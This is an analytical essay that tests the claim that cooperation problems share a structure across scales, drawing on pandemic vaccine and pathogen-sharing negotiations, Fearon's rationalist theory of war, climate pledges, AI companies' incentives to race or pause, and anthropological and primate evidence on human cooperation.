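Governments began reserving COVID-19 vaccine doses before there were any to buy. Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that 51 per cent of the doses reserved by 15 November 2020 were for high-income countries, home to 14 per cent of the world's people. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

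Two groups of modellers estimated the deaths that resulted. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021. They assumed that the missing doses would be additional, not taken from other countries. Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick instead modelled a fairer division of the existing doses, and found that it would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths. Both results depend on assumptions about new variants and how long people would have kept their distance, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

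This was a failure of cooperation only if rich countries would also have gained from sharing vaccines more equally, which is less certain. In 2022, Yang Ye and colleagues concluded from another model that unequal vaccination gave rich countries only limited and short-lived benefits, because uncontrolled spread elsewhere produces new variants that reach them too. If that conclusion is wrong, part of the dispute was about how to divide a fixed supply rather than about a gain that everyone missed. It is easier to argue that an agreement made before a pandemic benefits everyone, because the parties have different things to trade at that point.

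Export bans were a clearer case of countries harming each other. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports, mostly of masks, gloves and other medical goods. Each government had a reason to impose a ban, because it keeps supplies at home whatever other countries do. But countries also rely on each other's exports. Pfizer's vaccine, for example, has 280 components from 19 countries.

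India's Serum Institute, the largest vaccine maker in the world by volume, was to be COVAX's main supplier. India largely stopped vaccine exports in March 2021, when its own cases surged. The next month, the company's head publicly asked the American president to lift export restrictions on raw materials the company needed. That spring, Italy also blocked 250,000 doses on their way to Australia. Each government could say it was protecting its own people, but its restrictions made it harder for other countries to protect theirs.

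### Indonesia keeps its viruses

The dispute over sharing is older than COVID-19. Since 1952, national laboratories have sent influenza viruses to a WHO network, which uses them to track the disease and choose vaccine strains. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had more deaths from the bird flu H5N1 than any other country, learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had sent its samples for free and could expect to be among the last countries to get the vaccine. By early 2007 it had stopped sharing samples.

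The refusal made everyone less safe, including Indonesians, because scientists could no longer follow how the virus was changing in the country with the most deaths. But it also led the WHO's members to adopt a framework for pandemic influenza in 2011. Under the framework, manufacturers pay towards the network and sign contracts that should give the WHO roughly a tenth of vaccine production in a flu pandemic.

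A simple game shows why Indonesia wanted a contract rather than a promise. A country finds a new virus and decides whether to share it. If it shares the virus, vaccine-making countries then decide whether to share the vaccine.

| What happens | Country with the virus | Vaccine-making countries |
|---|---|---|
| It shares the virus, they share the vaccine | 3 | 3 |
| It shares the virus, they keep the vaccine | −1 | 5 |
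| It does not share the virus | 0 | 0 |

Once the makers have the virus, they gain 2 by keeping the vaccine. The other country expects this, so it doesn't share the virus, and both sides get 0 instead of 3. A contract signed in advance solves this commitment problem if the makers would lose more than 2 by breaking it.

The 2009 flu pandemic supports the fear. The United States promised a tenth of its vaccine to poorer countries, but when production ran late, the American health secretary said that Americans at high risk would get the vaccine first.

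### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to prevent a repeat of the COVID-19 crisis of 2020 and 2021. Under the treaty's central exchange, in Article 12, countries would quickly share pathogens that could cause a pandemic, along with their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would make 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produced them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The fixed share was one of the developing countries' key requests, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025).

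The negotiators left the details for a later annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" (PABS). According to MyJoyOnline, no country can sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

Nearly all of the treaty's legal force would come from contracts between the WHO and manufacturers. The promises governments make to each other are much weaker. The body that reviews compliance must be "non-punitive", arbitration requires the written consent of both sides, and a country may give notice to leave after two years. On export bans, the parties only recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. This leaves a gap in the central exchange, because a government may still stop a vaccine shipment at the border even if the company has a binding contract to send a fifth of its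 vaccine to the WHO.

Countries have split into two camps over the annex. One consists of the African countries and the Group for Equity, which has 33 mostly developing members, including Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. The other includes the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and other rich countries, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*.

The developing countries offer samples and sequences but want contracts signed before anyone gets access. In the Africa Group's "federated model", countries or regions keep control of their data, and a manufacturer has to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using it. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) traces the demand to COVID-19, when poorer countries shared samples quickly but were the last to get vaccines. At the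 ninth round of talks, Algeria warned against a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The rich countries offer the production share and want fast access with as few conditions as possible. The EU's "hybrid model" would link existing laboratories and databases, many of them open. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the other side's approach "transactional". Indonesia replied at the September round that there is nothing odd about wanting to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

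The two proposals overlap more than the speeches suggest. According to Buder's analysis for a German political foundation, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), both include a laboratory network under the WHO, permanent identifiers that tie each sequence to its origin, and legally binding contracts. They differ on timing and scope. The EU and its allies argue that requiring every user to accept full obligations from the first stage of research would hurt small companies and lead scientists to bypass the system. They are probably right that someone who only wants to compare a new virus with human proteins shouldn't need the same contract as a vaccine factory.

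Rich countries also worry that developing countries won't keep their side of the deal. Many rich countries want a duty to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites sources who say the EU fears a country might find one and keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Many developing countries reply that they may discover such pathogens in remote animal populations and should be able to assess the risk first. Each side wants the other to commit first. One delegate said his side cannot accept a duty to share as long as rich countries resist contracts and early benefits. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for the developing countries' position.

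The developing countries' bargaining power depends on how long a pathogen stays in one place. Omicron was in the Netherlands before South Africa announced it, so a manufacturer could have worked from a Dutch sample. Pakistan replies that manufacturers need to get a sequence promptly, lawfully and traceably, which finding one somewhere doesn't guarantee. The first weeks do matter most, for vaccine makers and for everyone else, but a country's sample loses value while it holds out for better terms.

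James Love of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International has proposed attaching the conditions to products instead of data. Anyone could use a sequence, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting vaccine in a participating country. Researchers would be free of the conditions, and companies would have a strong reason to sign if large markets took part. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that a company approached years later "can just say no". Her objection is strongest when a company can sell everything it makes in countries that don't require the contract, which becomes possible in a pandemic.

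The annex was first due in May 2026, but the Assembly missed that deadline and gave the negotiators another year. A round in September produced little, and a ninth ended on 13 November, again without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the negotiators described "significant progress" on both access and benefits. They are judging their own work, so this is weak evidence until there is a text. Three more rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, and the aim is still to finish in time for the Assembly in May. Good mediators, or software that drafts compromises, may help with the wording, but the countries still need a reason to believe each other.

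### America leaves, and the money shrinks

The United States is taking no part in these talks. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the American government and Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, providing roughly 15 per cent of its income. With that money disappearing and other donors cutting back, the WHO's members reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

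Meanwhile, the United States is signing its own agreements with individual countries, some of which exchange pathogen data for health aid. A poor country may well be better off accepting such a deal than waiting for the annex. But each such deal gives the United States access to the data without any duty to other countries, and makes a shared system less valuable to those still negotiating it. In KBIA's report, Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares the deals to termites in a house under construction.

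Funding for pandemic preparedness falls well short of estimated need. In 2022, the WHO and the World Bank estimated that international sources would have to provide about $10.5 billion more each year. Donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank that year to help close the gap. It awarded a total of $885 million in its first two rounds, less than a tenth of one year's shortfall, though it is only one channel for funding.

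At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security rather than optional health spending (Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). In terms of the ten-country example, they were trying to convince each government that a surveillance unit is worth more than 5 to it, so that it will pay without waiting for the others. This could work for laboratories and early warning, but it might backfire for vaccines, because a government that sees doses as a security asset has even more reason to keep them.

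Some of the world's unreadiness comes from domestic politics rather than a cooperation problem between countries. The United States handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Americans would have had most of the benefit of new masks, so free riding cannot explain the failure to replace them. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra offered a better explanation in 2009. They found that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though, by the researchers' estimate, a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. A politician who neglects preparedness for this reason is responding to voters at home, and a treaty would not change that incentive.

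Preparation doesn't guarantee a good result either. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in 2022 and found no meaningful link between scores for pandemic preparedness and rates of COVID-19 infection. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. The preparedness scores mostly measure what a country can do within its borders, so the finding doesn't count against shared surveillance or vaccine contracts. But it suggests that the $31 billion a year would buy less safety in places where people don't follow public health advice.

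## Is it the same problem at every scale?

Dafoe and colleagues write that cooperation problems "share fundamental commonalities" whether they arise between people, organisations or states. They support this mainly with two sketches, about self-driving cars and pandemics, which is not much evidence for so broad a claim. War, climate change and the race to build more capable AI are harder tests of it, because the parties are powerful and often have no authority above them.

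### Why rational states fight

Fighting a war harms both sides, so they share an interest in avoiding it, even though one side loses whatever the other conquers. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) builds a model on this shared harm.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and the war costs each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war, so A's share can be anything between 40 and 60. (In Fearon's own example war costs 20 each, which widens the range to between 30 and 70.)

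The range is always as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so it doesn't disappear when one side is stronger. If A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 70 to A and 10 to B, and A's share has to lie between 70 and 90. This result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with territory and that the states can divide the prize or compensate each other for it.

When rational states fight, they miss a deal that both would have preferred, which makes war a cooperation problem. Fearon finds two convincing explanations. Either the states have private information and a reason to lie about it, or they can't trust each other to keep the deal.

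To see how lying matters, suppose A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B's losses from a war would be either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. B will let A have up to 60 if its losses would be 10, and up to 80 if they would be 30. A is certain to get 60 if it demands 60. If it demands 80, it gets 80 when B's losses would be 30, but when they would be 10 it gets a war, which is worth 40 to A. Demanding 80 is better for A on average once A thinks B's losses are more likely to be 30 than 10, so A may knowingly accept a nearly 50 per cent risk of war. B can't help by announcing its losses, because it would claim they were 10 either way.

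On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little difference. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would not risk, such as mobilising its army, and that brings war closer.

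This is Ana's scheduling poll with armies. She too risked losing the whole deal to get a better one.

States can also disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chances at 65 per cent, each expects 55 from a war, and no split of 100 gives both 55. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but telling Russia how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

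A deal can fail even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Each side can then expect 55 from attacking, and no split of 100 gives both sides that much. Repetition sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't do so here, because a state that loses the first round may not exist for the second. Fearon doubts that such extreme advantages have caused many wars. He thinks smaller ones matter because they narrow the range of splits that both sides will accept. If the attacker wins 55 per cent of the time, only splits between 45 and 55 will hold.

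He takes preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, more seriously. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining years. This year the odds are even, but from next year B's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent.

- If B fights now, it can expect half of 300, less 10, or 140.
- If B waits, it gets at most 100 this year. After that it can insist only on what a war would bring it, which is 10 per cent of 200, less 10, or 10. The total is 110.

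So B attacks. An even split every year would have given each side 150, but A cannot commit to keep sharing once it is strong. B is afraid of the peace terms it would have to accept then, not of an invasion by A.

Fearon finds prizes that seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne in 1870, a weaker explanation for war, because states can pay each other or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that even when a prize can't be divided, some deals are better than war. A fair lottery for the territory is worth 50 to each side, while fighting is worth 40. But the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize, so this is also a commitment problem.

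Fearon deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while their soldiers suffer. Wars started by such leaders may have little to do with two states failing to reach a bargain.

### Who pays for cutting emissions?

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms every country, whoever emits it. Suppose it does $100 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers 2 per cent of the damage saves itself $2 by not emitting that tonne. If it considers only its own interests, it will make only the cuts that cost less than $2 a tonne, although the world would gain from every cut that costs less than $100. The incentive is the same as in the example of ten countries and a surveillance unit.

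Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge, and nobody can fine a country for a weak one. The UN Environment Programme compares the pledges with the agreed temperature goals every year. Its October 2026 report puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Limiting the peak to 1.7 to 1.8°C, the lowest still possible, would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent by 2035. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if countries carried them out in full, which is between a quarter and a third of the cut needed.

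Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the 2035 shortfall at 16 billion tonnes a year, or 6 billion if the aim is only to stay below 2°C. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully delivered pledges lead to 2.6°C.

The difference between climate pledges and policies has narrowed, mostly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and the UN's analysts replaced its pledge with its current policies in their calculations. There was little real progress, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains.

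Countries' climate pledges add up to too little, as free riding would predict, but free riding is not the only possible explanation. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher demand for electricity and a revival of coal power, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). A president who calls climate change a hoax isn't free riding in the usual sense, because he doesn't think there is a problem to solve.

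The problem also shrinks when emissions cuts get cheaper. A country that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest source of electricity doesn't need other countries to cooperate. Countries have installed solar power seven times faster than experts expected a decade ago, according to the head of the UN's climate body (quoted in Hindustan Times, *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century*, 2026).

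In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed changing the incentive through a climate club, whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, a country gained 4 by not contributing, so a tariff that cost it more than 4 would make contributing worthwhile. Nordhaus's simulations suggested that a tariff of a few per cent could hold a large club together at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but that $100 was much harder to sustain.

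Punishment usually hurts the punisher too, so each member has a reason to leave it to the rest. Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because large importers can gain from modest ones. But outsiders may retaliate, and a club with few members has little leverage, so the first to join need to believe that others will follow. The European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied to imports such as steel and cement since January 2026, is narrower. It depends on the carbon emitted in making the goods, so it has little effect on a country that sells Europe few of them.

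### Why an AI company may not slow down alone

An AI company that slows down to make its systems safer gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and staff. Whether this is a social dilemma depends on how bad the company thinks a disaster would be for itself.

Suppose two equally matched companies compete for a lead worth 100. Each can race or pace itself. If both do the same, each has an even chance of the lead. If only one races, it wins the lead for certain. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is zero if both pace themselves, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do. These numbers are invented, but they show how the game changes:

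| A disaster would cost each company | Both pace | One races: racer, other | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 each | 80, −20 | 20 each | Both race |
| 300 | 50 each | 40, −60 | −40 each | Both pace, or both race |
| 600 | 50 each | −20, −120 | −130 each | Both pace |

The top row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The middle row is a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. In the bottom row, each company slows down regardless of what its rival does, so they have no cooperation problem to solve. Two sincere chief executives may therefore disagree about whether a slowdown is possible because they disagree about the danger.

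Real competitors are rarely evenly matched. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, accounts for this gap and for doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of catastrophe would end the laggard's sprint, but a shortage of chips would not.

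Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company with a long lead can slow down and still win, but one level with its rivals cannot count on that.

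The obvious alternative is to slow down together. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause the relevant work, and other developers should be told and pause too. Later, in 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for the ability to slow development if necessary. OpenAI responded that the world may need to slow development at some point. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that slowing down would require companies, and eventually governments, to cooperate, and that it will be too late if they don't prepare in advance.

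In September Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that safety work needs time to keep up with AI's capabilities, and that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law.
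3. Governments try to reach agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not treat as an endorsement of the whole plan. So the companies have promised the step that each can take without falling far behind its rivals. But that step could help with the others, because no company will keep to a speed limit for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

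Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. If Trump is right about the stakes, Fearon's example of the declining state applies. Neither government could trust the other to share power after winning, so neither would want to risk coming second.

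At the end of September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A few days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. A law would solve the commitment problem between American companies, much as a toll does for drivers, but it would not bind companies in China.

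### Does it matter how many parties there are?

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic economic argument that cooperation is harder in large groups. In a large group, each member gets only a small share of the benefit from their own contribution, nobody notices if one member stops contributing, and organising everyone is expensive. Olson concluded that large groups rarely supply public goods unless members are rewarded or penalised for what they personally do. Nordhaus's tariff is a penalty of this kind. A small group may do better because one member may gain enough from the good to pay for all of it.

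Olson's argument fits the team whose members share £60 for an extra hour well, because each new member takes a share of the money. A disease surveillance unit, by contrast, is worth 1 to each country whether there are ten or a hundred, so a bigger group does not weaken any country's reason to fund it. A bigger group may even be more likely to include one country rich or frightened enough to pay.

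The number of parties can also be misleading. Nearly 200 governments take part in climate talks, but the G20 accounts for three quarters of emissions. Nor is the number of parties what matters most, since traffic involves more parties than any of these other problems but isn't the hardest to solve, and war involves the fewest but isn't the easiest.

| Case | Main parties | Can they see what the others do? | Who can enforce a deal? |
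|---|---|---|---|
| Braess's drivers | 4,000 | Yes, with cameras | The city |
| Ana and Ben | 2 | Only if their calendars are honest | A manager, up to a point |
| War | Often 2 | Partly; armies hide their plans | Nobody |
| Emissions | About 20 large emitters | Fairly well | Nobody, though trading partners can penalise |
| Advanced AI | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Poorly from outside | Each government, but only at home |

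The city can make 4,000 strangers pay a toll, while two states on the edge of war have no higher authority to appeal to. Users of shared pastures and fisheries have often policed one another without relying on a government, as Elinor Ostrom documented, but they could watch their neighbours and would meet them again next season.

AI companies are few enough to negotiate, but their work is hard to observe. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. The opinion writer in The New Indian Express points out that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. That is somewhat too pessimistic if evaluators work inside the building. However, letting in the other country's inspectors would be a considerable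 step for China or the United States.

The number of parties also depends on who is counted. Dafoe and colleagues rightly call the problem "relatively well defined" for any given situation and set of agents, but the choice of agents can determine the answer. In the table of racing companies, a company's loss from a disaster is limited to what it can lose itself, while most of the harm might fall on people outside the company. If those people counted as parties, the top row could turn into the bottom one. People born in 2100 have a stake in emissions but can't take part in the talks. Customers usually suffer when companies agree to limit output, which is why Amodei's second step needs an antitrust waiver.

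### Which good outcome?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a more basic objection in 1991. He argued that the parties to many international disputes disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to choose, rather than being stuck at one that is bad for everyone, and that power settles the disagreement. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without someone else losing.

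One of his examples was radio. If two countries broadcast on the same frequency, neither can be heard properly, so both gain from dividing up the frequencies, but each wants the better ones. Nine of the 144 simple games have this structure.

Fearon's model contains the same dispute. Any split that gives state A between 40 and 60 avoids war, which saves the two states 20 in total. Within that range, one state's gain is the other's loss. If A's chance of winning a war rises to 80 per cent, the range moves to between 70 and 90. Splits in both ranges are equally efficient, but the weaker state's share could fall from 60 to 10, and it may well not regard that as successful cooperation.

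A slowdown in AI raises the same question, because a limit that starts from today's positions favours whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The *Global Times* made a similar complaint on behalf of China. A proposal can be sincere and still benefit the person who makes it. The dispute over sharing viruses and vaccines is partly the same kind of problem, since both sides want an exchange but disagree about its terms.

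Krasner's objection shows that pointing to the gains from cooperation may not help much, even if the gains are real, because the parties often know about them already. The parties also can't always secure the gains first and argue over shares later. A state that bluffs to get 60 instead of 50 may end up in a war that leaves it with 40. Fearon added in a 1998 article that a long future together makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because the parties will live with its terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for better ones.

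### What carries over

The claim that these problems share a structure holds up well as an account of what goes wrong. Ana's poll and the crisis of 1914 involve the same calculation, and so do a small country's emissions and an hour of unpaid work in a team of four. Someone who understands the small case knows to ask of the large one what each side is hiding, whether it will later want to break the deal, and who gives something up for benefits that go to others.

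The similarity across scales is a much weaker reason to expect that remedies will transfer. A toll needs an authority to collect it, and repeated play only helps if the parties can survive a loss. Ways of checking what others are doing probably transfer best. An accurate shared calendar, an arms inspector and an evaluator inside an AI company all serve this purpose, though getting a state to admit an inspector is also a bargaining problem. Checking also doesn't settle who should get the larger share of the benefits.

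Dafoe and colleagues are more careful about scale than their abstract suggests. They don't expect the new field to focus on global problems immediately, and mention them to show how valuable better cooperation could eventually be. Their case for starting work doesn't assume that a method for drivers would also work for states, but the trillions of dollars and millions of lives they cite depend on something like that assumption, and there is still little evidence for it.

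## Does human success rest on cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues defend premise 2, that human success rests on cooperation, in a single paragraph. They argue that a lone human without inherited tools and skills can't achieve much, and that modern technology required a growing community that passed its knowledge down the generations. Anthropologists and biologists have much more evidence on the question, but what it supports depends on what counts as success and cooperation.

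### Success compared with whom?

Humans are not the most successful form of life by every measure. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that humans have nearly nine times the mass of all wild mammals combined, but bacteria have more than a thousand times the mass of humans. Other apes are a more useful comparison. At most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild, all in tropical Africa. There are more than eight billion people, and foragers with stone tools settled every continent except Antarctica.

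Cooperation can't be sufficient for this kind of success. Chimpanzees hunt and patrol their borders together. Neanderthals killed large animals in groups and cared for their injured, but still died out around 40,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but probably numbered only a few million until people began to farm. More plausibly, cooperation was necessary, alongside large brains, skilled hands and a favourable climate.

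People can also learn from each other without cooperating. A girl can learn to tie a net by watching her neighbour, whether or not the neighbour wants her to. But if the neighbour spends an afternoon teaching her, the neighbour gives up her own time and needs some reason to do so. Much of the best-known evidence for premise 2 is about learning, so it supports the premise only where the learning depends on someone's help.

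### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If larger brains made humans better at everything, small children should outdo apes on all kinds of tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks involved objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and others involved people, such as following someone's gaze.

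| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks involving objects but far better on tasks involving people. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from their group, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills. The researchers call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

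Nearly half of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks comes from just three trials per participant. The overall social score averages three groups of tasks, and one group consists only of those trials, which tested whether participants copied a demonstrated solution. Without that group, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that such studies confuse species with upbringing, because they compare Western European children with captive apes that have had little experience of European ways of interacting. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and were bolder than the children in a separate temperament test. But contact with a carer is different from growing up in a family that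 points at things and talks about them all day. The children had also been using language for about a year. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children and apes differ at that age, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference is inborn.

Results from other species raise doubts about how much the tests can measure. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) found that apes did not generally outperform monkeys, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) found that ravens did about as well as great apes. Tests that barely separate ravens from chimpanzees may also miss differences between chimpanzees and children, so the equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem.

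None of the 16 tasks required two participants to work together. Understanding what others intend is also as useful for cheating them as for helping them, so evidence about cooperation has to come from elsewhere.

### Shared intentions

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the 2007 study, thinks the decisive difference is "shared intentionality". *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) quotes his definition, in which people who collaborate "share psychological states with one another". When two people carry a table together, each knows that they have a common goal and that the other knows it too. Two animals chasing the same prey might only be responding to where the other runs.

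Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello looked for this difference in 2006. An adult played or solved problems with a child or a chimpanzee, then suddenly stopped. Children under two and a half tried to get the adult to start again, sometimes even when the game offered no reward beyond playing it. Three young human-raised chimpanzees never did. In a later experiment from Tomasello's group, three-year-olds divided rewards more equally when they had pulled them in together than when the rewards had just appeared. Chimpanzees did not share more equally after working together.

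Three chimpanzees are a very small sample, and chimpanzees can cooperate well when they choose their own partners. Malini Suchak and colleagues gave a group of 11 adults an apparatus that worked only if two or three of them pulled at once. The animals were free to steal food or push each other aside, and at first they often did. By the end of the 2016 study, they had cooperated at least five times as often as they had competed, partly by avoiding or driving off freeloaders. So humans are not the only animals that can solve a simple social dilemma, though this doesn't mean chimpanzees think about a joint goal as people do.

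### Living with people who are not relatives

Biologists have a standard explanation for why animals help relatives at a loss to themselves. A gene that makes an animal help another can spread if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the other animal gains, and *r* measures how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. For unrelated individuals *r* is zero, so this explanation can't account for help between them, however large the benefit.

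*Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) examined who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies. The average person lived in a band with about 28 adults, and most members of a band were genetically unrelated. Hill and colleagues conclude that kinship cannot explain the extensive cooperation within these bands.

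That conclusion follows from the formula but leaves out in-laws. A man and his wife's brother share no recent ancestor, yet both have a genetic stake in her children. People who see each other every day can also return favours, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Today's foragers are also an imperfect guide to how people lived 100,000 years ago, because they are modern people and many live on land that farmers didn't want.

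The help these people give each other matters for survival. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues found that Hadza hunters in Tanzania failed to kill a large animal on about 97 per cent of the days they hunted. A hunter with those odds makes a kill about once a month, and then has far more meat than his family can eat before it rots. Ten such hunters who share their meat can expect some every three or four days.

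Hawkes doubts that hunters share meat as a form of mutual insurance. Everyone gets meat, including families whose men rarely catch anything, so hunting big game resembles providing a public good. She argues that neighbours claim a share because refusing them isn't worth a fight, and that good hunters gain status. Widespread meat sharing is therefore better evidence that foragers depend on each other than that they have agreed to do so.

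Shared child care is more directly connected to the size of the human population. Chimpanzee mothers raise their young mostly alone and give birth every five or six years. Forager mothers give birth every three or four years, while their older children still depend on adults for food. Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed child survival in 45 populations in 2008 and found that in every one with suitable data, at least one relative besides the mother improved a child's chances of surviving. Grandmothers often did, but fathers made little difference in many places.

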